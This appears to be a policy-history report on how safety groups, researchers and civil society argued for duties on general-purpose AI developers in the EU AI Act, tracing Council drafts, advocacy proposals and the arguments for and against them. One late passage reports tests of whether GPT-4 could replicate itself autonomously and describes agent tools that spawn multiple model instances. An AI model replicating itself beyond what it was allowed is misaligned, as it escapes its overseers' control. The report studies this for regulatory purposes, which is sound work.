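# How advocates pushed for general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act, 2021–2023

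## The 2021 proposal and why general-purpose models did not fit it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, adopted a much altered version in 2024. The law bans a few uses of AI and sets safety requirements for a longer list of uses. A separate chapter places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI). GPAI, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products.

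The Commission's 2021 proposal was mainly a product-safety law and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Over the next two and a half years, safety nonprofits, researchers and civil society groups argued that the makers of these models should have duties of their own. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules in November 2023, but a deal the following month kept two tiers of duties, with the stricter tier for the most capable models.

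### Product safety applied to AI

The Commission based its method on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's existing rules for goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer has to meet a set of safety requirements and go through a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that the product meets them. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product and can sell it anywhere in the EU. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal lists the alternatives that officials weighed, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, partly to keep compliance costs down.

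The memorandum names three levels of risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a summary page with the same date, counts four, and most later writing follows it:

- Unacceptable risk: banned outright. The list included social scoring by public authorities, manipulation through subliminal techniques that causes harm and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
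- High risk: legal, but only after a conformity assessment. This covered AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses that included recruitment, credit scoring, access to education and border control.
- Limited risk: a duty to disclose. People had to know, for instance, that they were talking to a machine or looking at a synthetic video.
- Minimal risk: everything else, with no new obligations.

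A system's risk class depended on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one product and minimal-risk in another, and software whose provider declared no sensitive use fell by default into the lowest class.

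Article 7 allowed the Commission to add high-risk systems to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed, and the first criterion for judging their risk was again intended purpose. The proposal also covered "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only in the risk management of systems that were already high-risk. Neither provision offered a way to regulate a model with no particular purpose, even if its maker could guess what customers would do with it.

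### One model in a spam filter and a hiring tool

Suppose that a company trains a language model and sells access to it. An email company builds a spam filter on the model. A recruitment-software firm uses the same model in a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys that tool. Under the April 2021 text the duties would have fallen like this:

1. The email company is a provider, but spam filtering is not on the high-risk list and the filter is not a safety component of a regulated product. It has no binding requirements to meet, though it could join a voluntary code of conduct.
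2. The recruitment-software firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The Commission listed recruitment because such tools can affect people's careers and livelihoods. Before selling, the firm has to run a risk management process, use training data that is relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give buyers usable instructions, make it possible for a person to oversee and stop the tool, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security.
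3. The same firm then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Article 43 called for an outside body only for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one. The Commission's reasoning was that professional certifiers had their experience in product safety and that expertise in auditing AI was still young. The firm signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and enters the tool in an EU database. After the sale it has to monitor the tool, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw the tool if it falls short.
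4. The employer is what the proposal called a "user". It has to follow the instructions, check that the data it feeds in are relevant, keep the logs, and stop using the tool and alert the provider after a serious incident. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* calls this use of the word counter-intuitive and observes that the proposal had no word at all for the person on the receiving end, here the job applicant.
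5. The model's maker has no binding duty. Recital 60 names suppliers of pre-trained models, alongside sellers of software tools and data, and states that they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers. A recital explains a law and creates no obligation of its own, and none of the articles on providers, importers, distributors and users turned this one into a rule.

The proposal defined an "AI system" as software that generates outputs for a given set of human-defined objectives. Lawyers could have disputed whether a model on its own met this definition, but the answer would have made little difference. The model's maker would have been either a supplier of parts or the provider of a system whose documentation named no high-risk use. The maker's location did not matter either, since the rules covered providers outside the EU who sold into it. Article 28 also provided that a company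 that changed the purpose of a high-risk system, or substantially modified it, replaced the original provider and took on its responsibilities.

The recruitment-software firm was therefore responsible for the quality of training data that it had probably never seen. A change to the system that affected its compliance required a new conformity assessment, so an update to the underlying model could force the firm to repeat the process. The proposal gave the firm no right to advance notice of updates from the model's maker. It could try to get information about the data and notice of updates by contract, if the maker was willing.

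Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, attribute the proposal's poor fit with general-purpose models to path dependence. The Commission had set out its approach in a White Paper of February 2020, which judged risk by sector and intended use. It kept that approach after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, that June. They add that the scandals of the late 2010s had led policymakers to picture AI as statistical software trained for one job, citing COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, and Cambridge Analytica, which profiled voters from their Facebook activity. The Commission's definitions moved in that direction. In 2018 it described AI as systems that act with some degree of autonomy, and in 2021 as software built with techniques from a list.

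The chronology is solid, but the account of what the drafters were thinking is an interpretation. Recital 60 complicates it a little, because the drafters evidently knew that companies sold pre-trained models. They seem to have treated such a model as one more component, and product-safety law generally holds the maker of the finished product responsible for its components. According to the memorandum, most respondents to the White Paper consultation also explicitly favoured a risk-based approach, and they wanted officials to assess risks sector by sector and case by case. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that this approach assigns risk classes by purpose, while general-purpose AI is by definition not limited to one purpose.

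### How an EU law is made, and where outsiders can act

The AI Act went through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which only the Commission can propose a law. The Parliament and the Council then each decide what changes they want to the Commission's text. Negotiators from the three institutions settle on a common version in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Outsiders have different opportunities to influence the law at each stage.

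Before its 2021 proposal, the Commission held a consultation, open to anyone, from 19 February to 14 June 2020. It drew 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, and 152 from academic and research institutions. Respondents also submitted more than 450 position papers. With so many submissions, any single one could easily be overlooked. The Commission had also appointed a group of 52 experts in 2018, whose ethics guidelines became the basis for the requirements on high-risk systems.

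The Council stage is much harder to observe. Officials from the member states negotiate in a working party, and the member state holding the Council's six-month presidency writes the compromise drafts. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Italy's comments on the proposal, is marked as meant for "a specific community of recipients". Advocates at this stage depend on contacts in national ministries and on leaked drafts. The stage ends when the Council agrees on its negotiating position, called a general approach.

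Parliament is the most accessible of the three. Its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties worked jointly on the AI Act under two lead negotiators, or rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who are named at the head of the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023). Individual members can table amendments, so an advocacy group needs only one willing member to get its wording formally considered. The wording may not survive, because the rapporteurs then bargain with the other political groups over a text that can win a majority.

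Outsiders do not take part in the trilogues, but companies and advocates can still reach the negotiators and the national capitals through meetings, open letters and the press, as both did in late 2023. Some details are also left to be settled after adoption, in technical standards and, for GPAI, in a Code of Practice that the Act provides for.

### Timeline, April 2021 to July 2024

Most of these dates come from European Sources Online, a documentation service on EU affairs.

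- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 29 November 2021: the Council presidency circulates a compromise text that mentions general-purpose systems.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its general approach.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position, with rules for foundation models.
- November 2023: France, Germany and Italy come out against binding rules for such models.
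- 8–9 December 2023: negotiators reach a political deal after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- 21 May 2024: the Council approves it.
- 13 June 2024: the two institutions sign the Act.
- 12 July 2024: the Act appears in the EU's Official Journal. It enters into force on 1 August.

A small number of officials and advocates were already working on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT made it an urgent question for people who had ignored it. The Council presidency's draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), predates ChatGPT by a year. Boine and Rolnick, however, write that European policymakers noticed the gap in the original proposal after ChatGPT came out, and Gstrein and colleagues describe legislators as surprised by its popularity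 in 2023.

### System, foundation model, GPAI model

Three terms for general-purpose AI recur in the drafts, and they differ in what the law would cover. They depend on the distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained core, such as GPT-4. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* describes an AI system as the physical product or software application built around or on top of such a core. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on models like GPT-4.

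The Council's 2021 and 2022 drafts used the term "general purpose AI systems", consistent with a proposal that regulated systems throughout. Parliament's 2023 position kept a definition of general purpose AI systems and added the term "foundation model" for a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament wanted to address problems such as language biases early in development, regardless of which product later used the model.

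The final law replaces the term "foundation model" with "GPAI model", which it defines as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, regardless of how the developer places it on the market. It defines a GPAI system as a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems.

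The choice between "system" and "model" determines who has legal duties. In the example above, a rule for systems applies to the recruitment-software firm, and it applies to the model's maker only if the maker also sells a general-purpose product such as a chatbot. A rule for models applies to the maker even if the public uses the model only through other companies' products. The final duties on GPAI developers are rules for models.

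### The groups that pressed for model rules

The organisations that wanted duties for model makers had different reasons for wanting them, and very different means.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in the United States in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially advanced AI. A very large gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made it the richest of the specialist groups. According to FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, it commented on the White Paper, published an open letter from European AI researchers before the proposal came out, and issued a position paper in August 2021. It also runs a website and a newsletter about the Act, and a general newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers.

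The Future Society is a much smaller nonprofit that grew out of Harvard's Kennedy School. It works on AI governance in Europe and the United States, and its concerns are close to FLI's. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, is smaller still, but its three founders, Catelijne Muller, Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe, had all served in the Commission's group of 52 experts and had first-hand knowledge of the file.

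The AI Now Institute made the same demand for different reasons. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017 to study the social consequences of AI, and its recent work concentrates on the power of the few companies that can afford to build the largest models. Mozilla, the nonprofit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, has far more staff than any of the policy groups and gets most of its income from search engines, with Google paying the most. It also has its own stake in how the law treats open-source software.

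The Irish Council for Civil Liberties is a general human rights organisation with a unit that specialises in data protection and technology companies. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of several dozen organisations that often campaigned on the Act with Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. General-purpose AI was a secondary subject for these groups. They campaigned mainly on facial recognition, policing and migration control, and their broader complaint was that a law built on product safety gave too little weight to fundamental rights.

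## How general-purpose AI entered the Council's drafts, 2021–2022

The Commission took public comments on its proposal in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Several respondents pointed to the gap for general-purpose systems, but they mainly described the problem. By March 2022 FLI had gone further and was writing articles that a member of Parliament or a national official could copy into the law. Between those dates the Council wrote its first provision on general-purpose AI, which did roughly the opposite of what these respondents wanted.

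### The August 2021 consultation

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. According to a literature note on the paper, its main recommendations were that the law should protect fundamental rights better, do more for innovation in Europe, and account for the full range of AI's risks, including future ones. In discussing risks, FLI cited GPT-3, which had produced sentences linking Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder.

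That example is awkward for a law organised by use, because GPT-3 had the bias before any customer chose a purpose for it. A product built on the model could inherit the bias whether or not the product was on the high-risk list.

Risto Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that FLI and other stakeholders warned in the consultation that the proposal did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories. Uuk, who heads European policy and research at FLI, is crediting his own employer with foresight five years after the event, but at least one other response from the same month supports his account.

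Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, academics from two research centres at Cambridge and a university in Valencia, supported the Commission's risk-based approach in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). They worried that companies would increasingly adapt off-the-shelf systems, such as GPT-3 or DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for sensitive jobs such as making decisions in legal or healthcare settings. They found it unclear whether the original developer or the adapting company would then have to meet the requirements, and they expected this to create loopholes. They urged the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems before such systems dominated the market.

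This request was more modest than later ones. Clarke and colleagues wanted rules for high-risk uses and did not ask for duties that would apply to developers however their systems were used. They drafted replacement wording for several other parts of the proposal but not for this part. They also suggested that the public database of high-risk systems might one day need to record each system's parameter count and training computation. The final law uses computation to help identify the most capable models, though no evidence links that choice to this submission.

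ALLAI addressed general-purpose AI in a policy paper that FLI was citing by March 2022. The paper was mainly about the burden that the proposal left on downstream companies.

### Article 52a exempted general-purpose systems by default

Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. Eighteen member states sent it written comments on the first 29 articles, and the presidency used these and the Council's discussions to write a partial redraft. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) mostly reworks Articles 1 to 7, but the presidency also added a new title with a single article on general-purpose AI systems. Article 52a had four paragraphs:

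1. Selling, putting into service or using a general-purpose system did not, on its own, bring that system under the Act.
2. Anyone who sold such a system under their own name, or used it, for a purpose that the Act regulated became the provider.
3. So did anyone who built it into a system with a regulated purpose, with or without modifying it.
4. These rules applied whether or not the system was open source.

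Accounts of this article conflict. According to Uuk, the presidency was suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, the "earliest hint" of a gap in the use-based structure. Open Future, a European think tank that works on digital openness, gave the opposite reading in the title of its short notice, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

The text supports Open Future's reading. The presidency explained in its covering note that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose, and that putting one on the market should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Recital 70a went further and listed the makers of such systems among the people who contribute to AI development "without being providers". Uuk is right in a narrower sense, because this was the first draft to treat general-purpose AI as a category of its own, and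 later drafters could attach duties to that category.

The exemption was also broad. The presidency defined general-purpose systems only in the recital, as systems able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as image or speech recognition, question answering and translation. That wording would have covered both GPT-3 and a program that only transcribed speech.

For the language model inside a hiring tool, Article 52a mostly made explicit what the Commission's proposal already implied. But the words "or uses" in its second paragraph had a new consequence. An employer that skipped the recruitment software and ranked applicants directly with a general-purpose system would have become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that the proposal placed on the recruitment-software firm. Few employers could have documented the training data of a model that another company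 had built.

### FLI's four articles

In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, which covers ten subjects, starting with general-purpose systems. It reads like a list of parliamentary amendments, with legal wording followed by a justification. In May FLI published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which repeats the March paper's four articles on general-purpose AI unchanged. It adds an introduction for readers new to such systems, with examples such as GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and PaLM and a graph of the computation used to train them.

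For the definition in Article 3, FLI took over the Slovenian recital's wording, including its list of functions, and added that the system must be "able to have multiple intended and unintended purposes". Its justification used image recognition as an example. A program that spots skin cancer has one intended purpose, and a program that spots potholes has another. A program that can do both has two, and a general-purpose system can have many more, along with uses its developer never planned. The definition therefore depended on what a system could do. FLI wanted the law to cover these systems by default, and it credited Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, with suggesting a version of this in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee.

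**Article 4a, the duties.** Providers of general-purpose systems would have to:

- meet the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)
- meet the other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible"
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse
- give users and others in the supply chain instructions and safety information
- check regularly for new risks, including risks that come to light through novel uses
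- register the system in the EU database

The first two duties divide the high-risk requirements by what a developer can do without knowing the final use. A developer can still measure accuracy and defend its system against attack, but it cannot fully design human oversight for a workplace it knows nothing about. The third and fifth duties address the weakness in the Commission's text, which considered "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems that were already high-risk.

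Under Article 4b, a notified body (an independent certifier approved by a member state) would examine the developer's quality management system and technical documentation before release. If the system passed, the developer would sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. This was stricter than the Commission's treatment of the hiring tool, whose provider could assess its own work. The certificate would confirm compliance with the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, although Article 4a required full compliance with only one of them. FLI did not explain what a certifier should do with a system that met the others only as far as possible.

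Under Article 4c, the original developer would be the provider by default. A company that put the system to a new purpose or substantially modified it, the circumstances listed in the Commission's Article 28, would become "one of the providers". In its justification, FLI stated explicitly that several companies could be providers at once, including the initial builder and the firms that adapted its system. The article was less clear, because its last sentence made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". A model company could have argued that its duties ended once a customer had changed the system, the outcome FLI wanted to prevent.

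In the March paper, FLI also asked for the planned AI Board to monitor general-purpose systems and judge whether the rules for them were working. The Board would be a body of national regulators that advised the Commission. FLI gave the example of GPT-3, which could do calculations as well as generate text once it had grown beyond a certain size. FLI noted that Parliament's industry committee had proposed something similar.

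None of the four articles had a threshold for size or capability, so a small company's general-purpose system would have been subject to the same duties as GPT-3. FLI proposed no exception for open-source releases, and its proposal did not yet include the two tiers of the final law.

### The French redraft of May 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022, and the telecoms working party went through the Slovenian text on 11 January. On 13 May the presidency circulated a replacement for Article 52a (Council of the EU, *Text de compromis de la présidence*, 2022). This reversed the Slovenian approach, as the title of Open Future's notice indicates (*French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022).

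The French draft had its own Articles 4a to 4c. Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, and imposed some of the high-risk requirements on it. Those requirements refer throughout to a system's intended purpose, so the draft specified that, for general-purpose systems, every such reference would mean the possible high-risk uses. A model's maker could no longer avoid the requirements by naming no purpose. If customers might use the model for hiring, for example, its maker would have to manage the risks of that use. The Commission's list of high-risk uses still determined which systems the law covered.

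Two further changes mattered for the makers of models. The duties applied even if the maker sold the system as a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to its customer, so the draft covered more than finished products such as chatbots, although it used the word "systems" throughout. The presidency also required providers of general-purpose systems to give companies building high-risk products the information they need to comply, with protection for trade secrets. In earlier drafts, this request had appeared only in a recital.

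The French articles and FLI's compare as follows:

| | FLI, March and May 2022 | French presidency, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for "general purpose" | What the system is able to do | What the provider intends it to do |
| Systems with duties | All general-purpose systems | Those that may serve as, or in, a high-risk system |
| High-risk requirements | One in full, the others as far as possible | Risk management, data quality, documentation, instructions, accuracy and security; no logging or human oversight |
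| Unplanned uses | Assess foreseeable misuse and check regularly for new risks | Treat possible high-risk uses as intended |
| Conformity assessment | Outside body examines quality management and documentation | Provider checks its own documentation and development process |
| Information for other companies | Instructions and safety information | Whatever they need to comply, subject to trade secrets |
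| Exemptions | None | Small and medium-sized companies; providers that exclude high-risk uses |

The clearest loss for FLI was the outside assessment. The self-assessment was also lighter than the one the Commission had planned for the hiring tool, because the presidency left out the step in which a provider verifies its quality management system.

Article 4c could have removed much of what Article 4b granted, because it exempted a provider from all of Article 4b if the provider explicitly ruled out every high-risk use in its instructions or accompanying information. A model company could have forbidden recruitment, credit scoring and the other listed uses in its terms, and the recruitment-software firm would then have had no right to the information it needed. A firm that built on the model anyway would have breached those terms and carried the whole legal burden.

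The drafters included two safeguards. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion did not hold if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If the provider detected or heard about "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it had to take all necessary measures to stop the misuse. The effect of these safeguards would have depended on how strictly regulators read them. The maker of a popular language model nearly always has some reason to expect that a customer will ignore the terms, so a strict regulator could have refused the exemption to most of the companies that FLI was worried about. A lenient regulator could have accepted the clause and waited for statistics that Article 4c did not expressly require the provider to collect.

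The matching article numbers do not show that FLI influenced the Council's draft. FLI published Articles 4a, 4b and 4c on general-purpose AI in March, and the Council produced articles with the same numbers on the same subject two months later. But FLI reported in its May paper that the French presidency was considering moving Article 52a to 4a, so FLI may have chosen its numbers to fit a plan it had heard about. The contents overlap partly because both sets of drafters drew on the Commission's requirements for high-risk systems. FLI also wrote that several member states had commented on Article 52a, and any of them could have asked for the reversal.

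The presidency said it wanted a fairer balance between the makers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who might use them. The Council of the EU gave the same reason in a 2023 note, describing Article 4b as an attempt to distribute responsibilities along the chain more fairly. This is close to ALLAI's argument about the burden on downstream companies, which FLI had repeated at length. In its explanation, the presidency did not mention FLI's other concern, that these systems acquire abilities their developers do not expect.

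### The general approach of December 2022

The advocates were not satisfied. In June, Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Uuk, FLI's policy researcher, wrote about a large language model that Meta had recently released to researchers (*The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, 2022). They argued that the planned law put all responsibility for the safety of such systems on users, even though Meta admitted that its model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes. They criticised the "first partial compromise text", the Council's name for the Slovenian draft, but the French presidency had already replaced that draft's article in May. They may have been working from an older document, since the Council restricted the circulation of its drafts, or they may have thought that the French version still left too much responsibility with users.

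The Czech presidency took over in July and went through three more versions of the text. It held a debate on policy options on 5 July, presented a third compromise text in September and had the working party discuss a fourth on 25 October and 8 November. The civil society letter on general-purpose AI systems, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its key documents on the Act, dates from October, when the Council was close to finishing. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors unanimously agreed to send the text to ministers without changes, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December.

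The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) keeps the French draft's principle that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, and its exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses. The main change is that the requirements, which applied directly under the French text, would take effect under the Czech text only after the Commission adopted an implementing act. This is a follow-up measure that a committee of national officials votes on, and it would set out how each requirement worked for general-purpose systems. Before adopting it, the Commission would have to hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment covering technical feasibility, the market and the relationships between companies in the supply chain. The Commission could use further implementing acts to specify how model makers and downstream providers should cooperate.

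The presidency said the change would let member states keep the "final say" on how the requirements applied. The change can also be defended on practical grounds, because nobody had worked out in detail how to apply the high-risk requirements to a language model. But model makers would have had no specific requirements to meet until the Commission had finished its assessment and national officials had voted, and a government that disliked strict rules would have had a second chance to weaken them.

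BusinessEurope (2022), the federation of national employers' organisations, objected even to this version. It said on 30 November that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the risk-based approach and went beyond the Commission's proposal. It warned that Europe would be cut off from products that used such systems in high-risk areas, and that the effect on open source was unknown. It called for a full impact assessment with all stakeholders. Twelve days earlier, the ambassadors had approved a text that already required an impact assessment, so the statement did not produce that clause, although businesses may well have made the same request in private before then. BusinessEurope also objected to leaving the classification of high-risk systems to an implementing act, because companies could not invest with certainty while they waited, but it did not make that complaint about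 general-purpose AI.

Germany supported the general approach but said in the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) that certain aspects needed improvement, referring to its written comments of 8 November. It asked that these points be seriously considered in the negotiations with Parliament, whose committees had planned to vote on their own text in the first quarter of 2023.

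## The arguments over placing duties on model developers

In its general approach of December 2022, the Council accepted in principle that the makers of general-purpose systems could have duties of their own. Industry associations still rejected the idea and wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Advocates made five main arguments for duties on developers. The arguments overlap, but they support somewhat different rules, which affects which developers a law should cover.

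### Small firms cannot repair a model they did not build

ALLAI developed the value-chain argument, and FLI adopted it in 2022. It runs as follows:

1. The Act makes the company that sells a high-risk product responsible for meeting the requirements.
2. Many of these companies will build on a model that someone else trained, because they cannot afford to train one.
3. Some requirements concern things that only the model's maker can see or change, such as the training data.
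4. Unless the maker has duties too, the seller has to break the law, drop the product, or sign a declaration that it cannot check.

The claim that most needs evidence is that only a model's developer can meet some requirements. Muller (2023) tested this claim in *General Purpose AI*, a policy brief for ALLAI, by going through the high-risk requirements one at a time.

| Requirement | Muller's assessment |
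|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Reasonable to ask of the maker, especially for risks that reach customers' products |
| Data quality (Article 10) | The maker can meet the general standard and tell customers where the data fall short; data for particular groups of people depend on a use it can foresee |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Reasonable, given the maker's responsibility to its customers |
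| Logging (Article 12) | Customers cannot meet this unless the maker has built in the capability |
| Transparency (Article 13) | The maker can do nearly all of it, and customers may be unable to comply without it |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The maker probably has to build in the technical controls; it probably cannot meet the rule that two people confirm certain results |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) | The maker can meet these for uses it can reasonably foresee |

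The French presidency had left logging and human oversight, among other requirements, out of its duties for general-purpose systems. Muller thought these two were among the requirements that customers could not meet alone.

Muller somewhat overstated the case on logging. The recruitment-software firm can record every CV it sends to a language model and every score it gets back without help from the model's maker. It cannot record which version of the model produced the score unless the maker tells it. Muller also said she had not considered whether anyone could meet the requirements for such systems. If nobody can, the firm still has no product it can legally sell, even if the duties move to the maker.

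Small businesses made the same complaint. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which spoke for a network of 45,000 technology companies, warned that these companies would have no access to a model's source data and could not guarantee that its maker had managed risk and quality properly. The Alliance had a financial interest in the outcome, since these companies would save money if their suppliers paid for compliance. But its position weakened the claim that European business as a whole opposed duties on model makers.

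Some opponents conceded part of the problem. In the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), BSA, a trade association for software companies, and five other associations asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to share information about capabilities and limitations. Such information would help the recruitment-software firm document its tool but might not help the firm fix it. If the firm learned that the model gave lower scores to CVs from women, it could add its own checks or stop using the model, but only the maker could retrain the model from the start.

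The value-chain argument does not justify placing duties on the maker of a model that customers use only in spam filters. Muller proposed classifying a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker could reasonably foresee a high-risk use. She accepted that such systems might then always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even inside harmless products, and expected this to raise overall quality. Industry saw the coverage of harmless products as a reason to reject the rule.

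### One flaw in hundreds of products

The common-fault argument is that a few models support a very large number of products, so a flaw that survives when companies adapt a model turns up in every product built on it. Each company sees only its own share of the damage. It is therefore cheaper and more reliable to look for the flaw once, before the model goes on sale. The Future of Life Institute estimated in 2022 that a single failure could affect hundreds of applications. It expected that GPT-3's bias against Muslims could reach news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, along with products whose makers would discover the problem only by experimenting.

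Muller called such models "singular points of failure" and warned that they could make decisions more uniform. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another employer, but if most employers use tools built on the same model, the applicant may be rejected everywhere. She saw a similar danger in shared datasets. Researchers who study fairness often reuse a dataset about COMPAS, the American reoffending program, without checking it, although one analysis suggests that a processing error inflated its reoffending rate by more than 24%.

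How much of a model's flaw remains depends on what the downstream company does. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that application developers could reduce factual mistakes, but held that bias in the training data would increase discriminatory outputs whatever they did. The argument for placing duties on model developers works with a weaker claim, that downstream repairs are incomplete and every company has to repeat them.

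Duties that only large companies can afford might leave fewer models on the market. More products would then depend on each model, and a fault in one model would do more damage. The argument's supporters also rarely pointed out that, if the worry is how far a fault spreads, the strictest duties should go to the most widely used models, even if these are small and unimpressive.

### Abilities that nobody planned

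EU product law relies heavily on what the seller says a product is for. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that drain or reinforce the ground. The fabric must meet one standard under a road and another in a dam. They also describe a case in which a French court cancelled the sale of a pony. The seller had sold it for competitions, but it was two centimetres too tall to compete.

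The unpredictability argument is that a risk class based on a product's declared purpose will miss abilities that the developer does not know about. Large models trained on broad data sometimes develop abilities their developers did not aim for, and some of these can cause harm, so developers should have to look for them. FLI's example was GPT-3, which was trained to process ordinary language and unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs.

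Under Article 9(6) of the Commission's proposal, tests of a high-risk system did not need to go beyond what its intended purpose required. Boine and Rolnick point out that this limit can be sensible for a narrow tool. For a program that sorts CVs, checking for bias against protected groups might be enough. But the same limit would excuse the developer of a general-purpose model from testing for unexpected behavior.

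Muller also used an example from spring 2023. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, found it ineffective in preliminary experiments, and said that more tests were needed. Soon afterwards, programmers built AutoGPT and BabyAGI on top of GPT-4. These programs broke a human goal into tasks and carried them out, for example by opening a Google account and writing to a file. Muller saw a form of autonomous replication in BabyAGI because it started several GPT-4 instances at once. This overstates what BabyAGI did, since opening more sessions with a model is different from copying it. The example better supports the argument that customers can add abilities to a model after its maker has finished testing it.

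FLI accepted the objection that developers cannot have a duty to foresee the unforeseeable. It asked them to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse and then to keep checking for new risks after release. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument a better case for testing and monitoring than for the pre-release certificate that FLI also wanted.

### Harm that starts with the training data

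In April 2023, shortly before Parliament settled its position, researchers from the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and other organisations published the brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). Gebru is a computer scientist known for her research on racial bias in facial recognition. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutions and individuals who signed in support.

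Their argument concerned the people whom a model affects, including people who never use it. Its premises were that:

- companies may collect training data by scraping people's images or text without consent
- models can memorise and reproduce phone numbers, addresses and medical documents
- models can produce hate speech and reinforce the narrow or biased views in their data
- these harms arise whether a customer uses the model to screen CVs or to write poems
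- only the developer controls the choice of data and the design

Gebru and colleagues concluded that developers should be accountable for data and design from the start of development. They called the risks involved "inherently systemic" because they affect whole populations as well as individuals. The final law uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable models.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the harms occur however customers adapt the model. A careful company can filter out phone numbers or slurs before users see them, although the model still contains them and the next company may be less careful. Existing law also addresses some of these harms, and Italy's data protection authority was already investigating ChatGPT when the brief came out. But data protection law does not cover every stereotype a model may repeat, so it does not fully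 answer the argument.

The brief was particularly effective against the Council's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses. Gebru and colleagues compared such a disclaimer to the privacy notices that people accept without reading. More fundamentally, they argued that a statement about permitted uses cannot remove any harm that comes from the data.

### Extreme risks

Safety groups added a concern about what later models might make possible. FLI's article of November 2023 contains most of the steps:

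1. Foundation models can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens, which few other products can do.
2. Someone who wants to cause such harm can use the model directly and ignore its terms of use. No downstream company is involved that could prevent the harm.
3. Controls on how developers build and distribute a technology can reduce the damage even if it falls into the wrong hands.
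4. Developers should therefore have to test their models, with outside experts involved, before supplying them.

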